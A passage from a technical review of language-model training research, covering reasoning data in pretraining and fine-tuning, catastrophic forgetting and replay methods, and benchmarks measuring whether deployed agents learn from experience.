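Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs varied data and fine-tuning needs high-quality data. In pretraining, a large, varied collection of uneven quality raised the average score by 11 points, while a small collection of excellent long solutions raised it by only 2. In fine-tuning, the small collection scored 45.0% and the large one 31.5%. Part of the pretraining gap may come from repetition, because the model would have to go through the small collection's 1.2 million examples many times to fill 200 billion tokens. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a mathematical analysis, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data, provided the problems are not too hard.

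### When imitation is enough

Many researchers have held that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to memorise, while reinforcement learning teaches it to generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that this depends on the data, the length of training and the model. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter pretrained model on about 20,000 examples at a time, then tested it on competition mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

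| Fine-tuning data | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, with long exploratory reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same, with only the final solutions | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same problems, with short human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| A number game, with long exploratory reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

This is the clearest support so far for the argument that writers leave out most of their reasoning. Training on the search for a solution, including its dead ends and checks, helped far more than training on only the result, and it helped in subjects that the training data did not cover. Short human solutions, some of which skipped steps, made the model worse at programming and science. Even the number game, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, improved all three scores. The game contains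 almost no mathematical knowledge, so the model must have learned something from how the solutions proceeded.

The long solutions also gave the model many more tokens to learn from, which may account for some of their advantage. They came from a 32-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well. Fine-tuning passed that ability to another model, but doesn't explain how the original model acquired it.

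Short training runs can understate how well reasoning generalises. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the original model in all of these areas. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, though the two methods did not use equal compute.

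### What scale contributes

The benefit of well-chosen reasoning examples can depend on a model's size. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in the same way on the same data. The largest improved in every area they tested, and the next two improved less. The smallest gained almost nothing and became worse on some tests. It copied the length of the long solutions in the data without learning to use them.

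The best evidence on how scale and reinforcement learning work together comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in games that people had played online. The data contained only the moves, without the players' reasons. The team then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models by reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

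A model's loss on human games, measured before any of this later training, predicted how well it would solve puzzles afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a lot. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brought a larger improvement in models pretrained on more games, and a slightly larger one in bigger models.

This relation became tighter as reinforcement learning went on, whereas it should have faded if later training could make up for weak pretraining. The continuations that the models learned to write also came from a model pretrained on the same games, so no stronger player had to supply the reasoning. Enough plain records of human play gave the models much of what they needed.

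Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat in all but the smallest of the four models that the team tracked. Spending the compute on more pretraining instead often raised pass@16 more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These effects partly cancel out, which may be why pass@16 changed so little.

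Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted better performance at mathematics after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining made that performance improve faster.

Both tests used selected text rather than raw web text. The chess corpus was entirely about chess. For the mathematical model, 70% of the text came from a collection of web pages about mathematics and the rest from a corpus made for mid-training. The results show that more pretraining on relevant data improves reasoning after reinforcement learning. They do not show whether the same amount of unselected text would also improve it, or whether fewer but better games would have worked as well.

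Larger models also don't always gain more from training. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned an older 20-billion-parameter model on the number game, its AIME score rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%, while the newer 14-billion-parameter model gained 27 points. The older model was already weaker at reasoning before this training, perhaps because of the text it was pretrained on.

### From small models to large ones

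The experiments that control their data best use the smallest models, which least resemble frontier models. A 100-million-parameter model trained only on word problems is a poor guide to how much text of each kind a frontier model needs. If the rule that Gu and colleagues found for facts also held for reasoning, the share of school problems needed by a model a thousand times as large could be nearly 3,000 times as small, falling from 1% to about four tokens in a million. That is a long extrapolation from a different task, but it shows why 1% is not a reliable target for a large model.

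The pretraining data of large models also covers almost every common setting, so a setting must be completely missing much less often than in the experiments. The missing ones are more likely to involve new tools, private company procedures and problems that require an unusual combination of steps.

A model of any size should need to succeed occasionally to learn, because in standard GRPO a group of attempts that all fail provides no information about which was better. A larger pretrained model solves more problems from the start, so it has more to learn from. For problems the model still never solves, developers can add easier ones, reward correct steps or supply worked solutions.

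It is harder to judge how far the chess results apply to open-ended questions. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves and each puzzle has one correct solution, whereas an open-ended question has countless possible answers and often no program that can mark them. The similar pattern in mathematics makes it more likely that the link between pretraining loss and later reasoning is general, but mathematical answers are also easy to check. No comparable experiment has shown what data or reward would teach the kind of judgement that Epoch AI's tasks required, such as noticing that a surprising result comes from one's own mistake.

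## What decides whether a model forgets when it learns something new?

The reasoning experiments trained a model once and then tested it. A model that stays in use for years would need many more rounds of training to keep up with new facts and tasks, and each round changes parameters that its earlier abilities depend on. Even one round can damage those abilities. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short human solutions to mathematics problems, it became worse at programming and science.

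Catastrophic forgetting is a much older problem than language models. Researchers usually trace the idea to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who called it catastrophic interference. The networks that people studied at the time had a single hidden layer.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A network with two parameters can show why a model forgets. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both parameters start at 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for an old example with inputs (1, 1). Training it only on a new example, with inputs (1, 0) and a correct output of 3, raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for the old one has risen from 2 to 4 because both examples use w₁.

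The network could have given both right answers with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on the new example alone did not find these values because the output for that example doesn't depend on w₂. Training on both examples together would have found them. But if the network also had to learn a third example, with inputs (0, 1) and a right output of 5, no values would fit all three. So a model can forget because its training does nothing to preserve the old answers, or because no values of its weights can produce the old and new answers together.

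In a larger network, the damage depends on how much the internal representations of old and new material overlap. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked this out for a simplified network that stores facts:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}(k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$$

Here h_a is the internal state from which the network reads out an old fact a, n is the number of new facts, and δ_b is the error signal from a new fact b. The vectors k_a and k_b represent the subjects of a and b. If the subjects have nothing in common, k_b · k_a is zero and learning b does not affect a. Questions with similar wording have overlapping representations, so training on one affects the others.

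### Do larger models forget less?

Studies of model size disagree, partly because they measure different things.

The best-known evidence that size helps comes from image recognition. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned pretrained networks to tell apart five kinds of picture (task A), then another five (task B). They varied the learning rate and length of training on task B, and plotted the best accuracy on B that a network could reach for each level of accuracy on A. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on task A, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study with the same kind of tasks, a network trained with no measures to prevent forgetting lost close to 40%.

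Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Networks trained from scratch forgot about equally at every size. In the larger pretrained networks, the representations of different kinds of picture overlapped less, which would explain why new training disturbed them less. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that the width of a network's layers has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

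Translation experiments give similar results, but they show that the amount of new data matters too. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models with 0.2 to 8 billion parameters on some language pairs and tested them on others. Within each model family, the larger model forgot less. Fine-tuning on 117,000 sentence pairs did little harm to most models, but fine-tuning on 54 million did much more harm, and some translation-only models became almost useless on the language pairs left out of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on samples of the larger dataset, forgetting grew with each tenfold increase in sample size.

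How the target language was specified also mattered. On target languages missing from its fine-tuning data, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 64.0 on a translation-quality measure before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 65.3 with instructions in ordinary language and 60.9 with special language codes.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 released models with the versions that developers had started from. They counted individual questions, since an average can hide losses. If a model forgets 10% of the answers and learns another 10%, its score stays the same. They also corrected for lucky guesses:

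$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

F is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, a is its accuracy, and k is the number of answer options. On a four-option test, if accuracy is 80% both before and after training and F is 10%, then under the formula 1.3 points of F are due to chance, which leaves 8.7%.

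By this measure, forgetting was mostly low to moderate and somewhat lower in larger models. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, did most harm to knowledge of culture and general facts but often improved mathematics.

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found instead that larger models forgot more. The study trained models from one family on a series of instruction tasks. Its measure of lost domain knowledge was 9.5% for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 10.7% at 1.7 billion, 14.6% at 3 billion and 18.4% at 7.1 billion. The larger models started with higher scores, but all the models finished at similar levels.

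A third result is that size makes little difference to the trade-off itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models were better at other tasks to begin with, but models of every size had to give up a substantial part of those abilities to reach high accuracy on the new questions. (Their paper lists the study by Luo and colleagues among those in which size reduces forgetting, which reverses its finding.)

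| Study | Models | What it measured | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Mainly image networks, up to 87 million parameters | Best trade-off between two fine-tuned tasks | Larger models forget less |
| Liu and Niehues | 0.2 to 8 billion | Translation of language pairs left out of fine-tuning | Larger models forget less |
| Harmon and colleagues | Released models, including one of 32 billion | Individual answers that became wrong | Larger models forget somewhat less |
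| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Loss relative to a model's own starting level | Larger models forget more |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Trade-off between a new task and old benchmarks | About the same at every size |

In the main image experiments, the network learned the old task by fine-tuning, and its pretrained knowledge supported both the old task and the new one. In the other studies, the old abilities came mostly from pretraining or from the developers' own post-training, so a larger model had more to lose. The new training also differed. Harmon and colleagues examined models whose developers had strong reasons to avoid visible damage, while Luo and colleagues trained on one task after another. Harmon and colleagues note that they found far less forgetting than most research on continual learning has.

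The language model results mostly support the shuffling argument's prediction that size alone would not prevent forgetting. Increasing size often reduces forgetting but does not reliably eliminate it.

### Mixing old text into new training

Replay deals directly with the missing reason to keep old answers. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the training program adds a second term to the loss:

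$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

L_new is the ordinary next-token loss on the new material. L_replay penalises changes on old material, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. In the version that worked best, L_replay is the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the new model's, measured on old text. If the original model gave one continuation 90% and another 10%, the penalty is zero as long as the new model gives them the same probabilities.

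Developers who adapt someone else's model often can't get the text it was pretrained on. But a language model can write text that resembles its training data, and Marek and colleagues used this as the old material. It works because of a simple identity. Let π be the original model and θ the model in training. For text x sampled from π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\theta) + H(\pi)$$

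The left side is the ordinary next-token loss on text that the original model wrote. H(π) measures how unpredictable that model's text is, and training doesn't change it. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Computing the divergence directly gives a steadier training signal, because it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of just the one the original model sampled.

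In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. Without replay, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. When it practised on examples it had generated itself before each new task, the forgetting disappeared.

Marek and colleagues also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replaying the original pages nearly stopped the forgetting, and replaying text the model had generated itself worked as well. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and Niehues also found no clear protection from LoRA, so freezing the original parameters does not by itself preserve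 what a model does.

The largest experiment used a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that already followed instructions. Marek and colleagues taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with about 200,000 examples. To produce replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it write. It produced computer code, a discussion of Cinderella and passages resembling medical papers. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

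A KL penalty on another model's pretraining text worked equally well, but ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than using no replay. This is probably because next-token training taught the model to imitate unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only discouraged it from changing its predictions.

Replay also saves time, because it let the team use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, since each step changes the model less, but the model then needs proportionally more steps to learn the same material.

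This is good evidence for targeted training, but not for choosing better pretraining data. The replay text only had to represent what the model already did. It didn't have to be selected for quality or contain new information.

### Running out of room

Replay can't help if the model has no space for the new material. Other researchers estimate that modern language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could store 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual advice for making the best use of training compute is around 20 tokens per parameter.

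They then trained this model on Spanish while penalising changes to its English. It could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. A model of the same kind that had trained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English.

In a further test, they pretrained several 6-million-parameter models for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on Spanish, aiming for the same loss each time. With a weak penalty, all the models reached that loss but forgot a lot. With a strong penalty, the models pretrained the longest never reached it, even with 100 passes over the data. More pretraining at a fixed model size therefore made later learning harder.

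Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. That comparison favours the larger models in two ways. They have more capacity, and they have stored less in it because they need less text to reach the same loss. Replay still reduced forgetting more than size did. In tests with mathematics as the new subject, a KL penalty on old text removed most of the forgetting at every model size, while increasing size alone removed much less.

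Ramasesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting, with no sign that it became harmful. Their image networks may have had plenty of spare capacity. The researchers also measured forgetting of a fine-tuned task, so better general features from pretraining could help even if some pretrained knowledge disappeared.

Scaling up can therefore mean adding parameters, which gives a model more room for later learning, or adding training text, which uses up that room. Developers often train small models on much more text than the compute-optimal advice suggests, because small models are cheaper to run, and some have used up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. A training set of 15 trillion tokens comes to about 2,100 tokens per parameter for a model with 7 billion parameters, but only 15 for one with a trillion. If the small-scale results also hold for larger models,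 the largest models should have far more room for new material than the small ones that people run on their own computers.

That is a big assumption, because most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 20,000 times as large. Marek and colleagues also inferred how full a model was from its size and pretraining loss instead of measuring what it had stored. Most of their experiments added only one new task, so they do not show whether replay would still work after dozens of tasks.

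### Staying close to the original model

Replay requires text that represents everything a model should keep. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a way to predict forgetting from the new task alone, and found that this quantity worked best:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\right]$$

π₀ is the model before training and π the model afterwards. The formula measures how much the model's answers to the new task's questions have changed, on average. The larger the change, the more the model forgot about other things.

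Most of the evidence comes from a toy experiment in which researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing. For the digits, any number that matched the picture in being even or odd counted as correct, so any even number was right for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone, in about 500 runs for each training method, and measured how much it had forgotten about the clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models, the same type of curve explained 71%.

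Shenfeld and colleagues used this law to explain why reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings for both methods, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved at the new task, its benchmark scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the task was mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot model showed the same difference when it learned to pick up a can.

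The toy setting shows why. Suppose the network sees an even digit and gives each of the five even numbers a probability of 18% and each of the five odd ones 2%. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and strengthens the right ones, so the ideal outcome is 20% for each even number. If the answer key for supervised training always uses 0 for even digits, the network has to move all its probability to the answer 0. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.11 after reinforcement learning (ln(0.20/0.18)) and 1.71 after supervised training (ln(1/0.18)). Both networks answer every question correctly, but the supervised one has changed far more than it needed to.

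Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that under idealised conditions it ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. Real neural networks don't fully meet those conditions. The theorem and the example both measure KL divergence in the opposite direction from the law. In the toy setting, though, the divergence measured this way predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

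Penalising wrong answers did not explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Training a model only on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

If forgetting depends on how close a model stays to the original, supervised training should do as well as reinforcement learning when given the right answers to learn from. The toy task was simple enough to calculate the ideal "oracle" answers, which were all correct and changed the network's probabilities as little as possible. Supervised training on these answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another run, supervised training on the answers of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's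 results. The training method therefore mattered only through the answers it led the network to give.

No one can calculate such a key for a real language task, but the result suggests developers should prefer example answers close to what the model would already write. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change on the new task damages unrelated abilities, or whether the law holds for the largest models.

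Harmon and colleagues saw little difference between the two methods in released models, so they reported them together. Those models differed in their starting points, training data and amount of training, which could hide an effect that appears in a controlled experiment. The choice of method could also matter less in a full development process than in a single fine-tuning run.

### Knowledge that is hidden but not lost

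A model may still have the knowledge a test measures even when its score falls, which researchers call spurious forgetting. Earlier studies had found that a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples could bring back abilities that seemed lost. Palit and colleagues found a case in which continued training on new facts alone had the same effect.

Researchers trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of 2,000 people. They split the possible birthplaces, employers and other answers into two halves, one for each group. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of facts about the first group fell to 12%, yet for 86% of those facts, the model still ranked the right answer above all others in the first group's half. As training on the new people continued, recall partly recovered, although the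 old facts never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined.

Early in training, the new facts all shift the model towards the half of the answers they use. Because the questions about old and new people are worded alike, this shared shift also affects the old facts, and the model answers questions about them from the wrong half. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with them, and training reverses most of it. Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep building up and cause the lasting loss of old facts.

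The team then tested OLMo 2, a public model with 1 billion parameters, on 422 real-world facts, and it got 87% right. They trained it either on invented people, where the answers could not be guessed from the names, or on real products and their manufacturers. At several points, they removed the largest single component of the change that training had made to each parameter matrix, then tested the model again.

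| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the removal | New facts recalled | New facts after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts. So most of the knowledge that seemed to vanish in the first 80 steps was still in the model. However, the repair also removed part of what the model had learned.

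With the real products, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product partly predicts the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. However, the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model.

A single score after training can therefore overstate how much a model has lost, and this may affect all the studies of model size. Harmon and colleagues make the same point about their own measure. For a user, though, a fact the model can't produce is effectively lost until someone restores access to it.

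The distinction also helps explain what replay does. In the simplified network, replaying 16 of 128 old facts kept recall of the other 112 from falling below 50%, compared with a low of 17% without replay, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replaying these few facts prevented much of the shared shift but protected few of the others from gradual erosion. To preserve a particular fact, developers may need to replay that fact or closely related text.

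### Updating a model after deployment

Developers can add knowledge to a model by retraining it on an enlarged corpus, but this costs too much to do often. Repeated fine-tuning is cheaper, but the model may forget what it learned earlier, including safe behaviour. Many deployed agents avoid both problems by leaving the model's parameters fixed and storing records outside it.

Google researchers have proposed a method for changing the parameters regularly. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, divide a model's life into waking periods, when it takes in new material, and sleep periods, when it trains on text it has generated itself. Some parts of the model change often and hold recent information, while others change rarely. Before new training overwrites a fast-changing part, the system copies what that part holds into a slower one:

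1. The training program calculates the next update to the fast part but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new parameters to the slower part. It trains only these, so that the updated model behaves as the model did before the update.
3. It applies the update, switches on the new parameters and clears temporary ones left in the fast part by earlier sleep periods.

This addresses both causes of forgetting. Training on the model's own output teaches it to preserve old behaviour, and the added parameters give it the capacity to do so.

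In a second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice text about the new material. The program trains separate copies of the model on different pieces of this text and rewards the model for pieces that improve a copy's test results. This builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training text.

One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about passages after training on them, without having the passages in its input:

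| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without practice text | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing it could use. Most of the improvement came from training on rewritten material, which SEAL already did. The full method added two to three points.

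On the 2024 AIME problems, the copying stage alone raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 73.8% to 79.2%, while standard reinforcement learning reached 76.4%. The copying stage scored 78.2% without the added parameters, so they accounted for only about one point of the gain. Sleep also solved 80% of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but that test had only eight held-out tasks, and the researchers had excluded tasks that models could not solve under standard settings.

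A better test of continual learning required a model to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from its pretraining, one after the other. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of its gains when it had to handle both. Supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting in at least one language. A model with three stages of copying did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

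Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026 as a way to keep adding facts to a model without catastrophic forgetting. The experiments support this for short sequences of updates in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A deployed model might need thousands of updates, and each copying step uses additional parameters. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building these parameters into the model from the start and keeping them switched off until needed, which makes the method easier to run but limits how many are available.

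## Do deployed agents improve with experience?

Most deployed agents keep their parameters fixed, which avoids catastrophic forgetting, and learn from records stored outside the model. The software around the model, called a harness, adds these records to the model's input and lets it run code, send messages or use other tools. Experience helps only if the right record reaches the model and the model uses it well.

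### Learning without retraining

The simplest way to let an agent learn from experience is to keep its whole history in the model's input and rely on in-context learning. The input must fit in the context window, which often holds between 200,000 and a million tokens. When the history nears that limit, many harnesses have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. The model loses any detail that the summary omits.

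Other agents keep notes. In some, the model maintains a scratchpad, choosing what to keep, and the harness inserts it into every new input. In others, which use retrieved memory, a system such as Mem0 automatically extracts short memories after each step, stores them outside the model and adds only the most relevant ones to the next input. Agents with their own file storage can also save scripts to reuse in later tasks.

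*CLIN* (2023), an early agent from the Allen Institute for AI, showed that a model with fixed parameters could improve with experience. It practised tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated science world. Its memory raised its first-attempt scores by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks. Further practice added another 17 points in the new environments and 7 points on the new tasks.

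But a memory that helps with some tasks can do harm when an agent retrieves it for others. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes 12 rounds of code repair in which several families of tasks recur. With everything else held fixed, a stored skill that helped its own family raised or lowered overall performance depending on which tasks the agent could retrieve it for.

### Measuring what experience adds

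*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from experience by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on each problem. This comparison is needed because an agent that scores well late in a series of tasks might have scored just as well at the start. The benchmark, released in June, covers software repair, radio monitoring, survival rates for a fictional disease, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each domain has a hidden regularity that the agent can discover only by working in it.

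In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. It has to find out what the abbreviated column names mean, and that prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. After question 20, a migration renames one table, adds new columns and changes how the database stores some dates, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

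The normalised gain is the improvement due to experience, divided by the improvement that was possible:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{stateful}} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

The two averages are the reward per problem with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible average. On the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 points with experience and 8.20 without. The maximum was 40, so its gain was 13.85/31.80, or 43.6%. That percentage slightly understates the learning, because even an expert who knew the database would usually need a query to look up the answer. With one query per question, the maximum would be 37.3 and the gain about 48%.

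These are some of the June results, averaged over the six domains. The reward column compares each system with a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without experience, so it reflects a model's prior skill as well as its learning.

| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
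| Retrieved memory (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Scratchpad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory. The top system did use plain in-context learning, which also beat the scratchpad and the playbook. The evidence against Mem0 is weaker, because with the same model Mem0 matched the full history on gain and fell behind only on reward. On 25 November 2026, the live leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gave slightly different figures for the same 12 systems and had no results for newer models. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history still led on reward (19.6%) and shared the highest gain (24.1%) with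 Claude Code. Mem0's gain was 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

The series are also short, from 12 to 120 problems, which favours keeping the whole history in the input, and an agent that works for a year can't do that.

Results differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Claude Code achieved 65.1% of the possible gain in sales forecasting, where the hidden growth rates stayed constant. Hardly any system learned anything from the disease studies. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) over 120 hands with a scratchpad, compared with 317 when it played each hand without memory. Asawa and colleagues ran the version without memory only once, but the size of the gap suggests that Sonnet's notes on one opponent misled it about the next.

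### Old beliefs and hasty corrections

According to Asawa and colleagues, agents often stuck to wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The database migration shows why such beliefs are hard to notice. It adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place, so a query based on the old knowledge still runs and returns a plausible number instead of an error.

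Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the sales task, one agent twice gave the latest result more weight than years of earlier evidence about demand for a bed frame in New York. It first decided that it had forecast too many sales, and predicted about 228 a year for the next five years. Its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided that it had gone too low, and its next forecast rose from 321 to 580.

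In a third case, the agent ignored evidence it had. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which it couldn't identify from the current study's data. Earlier studies had measured the missing variables. The agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimates, which earned it almost nothing.

The agent needed to reason about how far a past observation still applied, so a larger memory would not have corrected any of these mistakes.

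### A harder exam without a control

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) comes closer to professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, a chip team relies on an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check security and write a notice for customers. It must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures.

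The test covered 17 combinations of model and harness. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best. The table gives the share of tasks in which it passed each level:

| Submissions allowed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79.2% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 42.2% |
| Two, with feedback after a failure | 85.8% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 47.7% |

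Feedback and a second submission raised the average by a median of 5.3 points across all 17 combinations. The feedback gave only the general area of the problem, not the answer.

The exam measures how much connected work agents can complete, but it barely separates learning from prior skill. A second submission gives the agent both feedback and another chance, so either could explain the improvement. The decline across levels doesn't show a failure to learn, because failing any level ends the task. Of the tasks in which Opus 5 reached each level with two submissions, it passed 66% at level 2, 69% at level 3, 85% at level 4 and 70% at level 5. These figures don't show learning either, since later levels have more requirements and the agent reached them only in tasks that suited it. The paper notes that isolating retained knowledge would require a matched run that wipes the agent's memory before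 each task.

Strict grading may also hold scores down. A submission has to meet every requirement, about 27 per level on average, and the automatic grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one requirement in more than half of all levels. Many of these errors wouldn't change the result, because the submission would have failed anyway, but a single error would fail a submission that met every requirement.

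The harness made a large difference. With the same six models and two submissions, the Hermes-Agent harness averaged 28.2% and the OpenClaw harness averaged 16.8%. The model parameters were identical, so the gap came from how each harness handled the work, including what it kept and reused.

### Ordinary tasks in one long session

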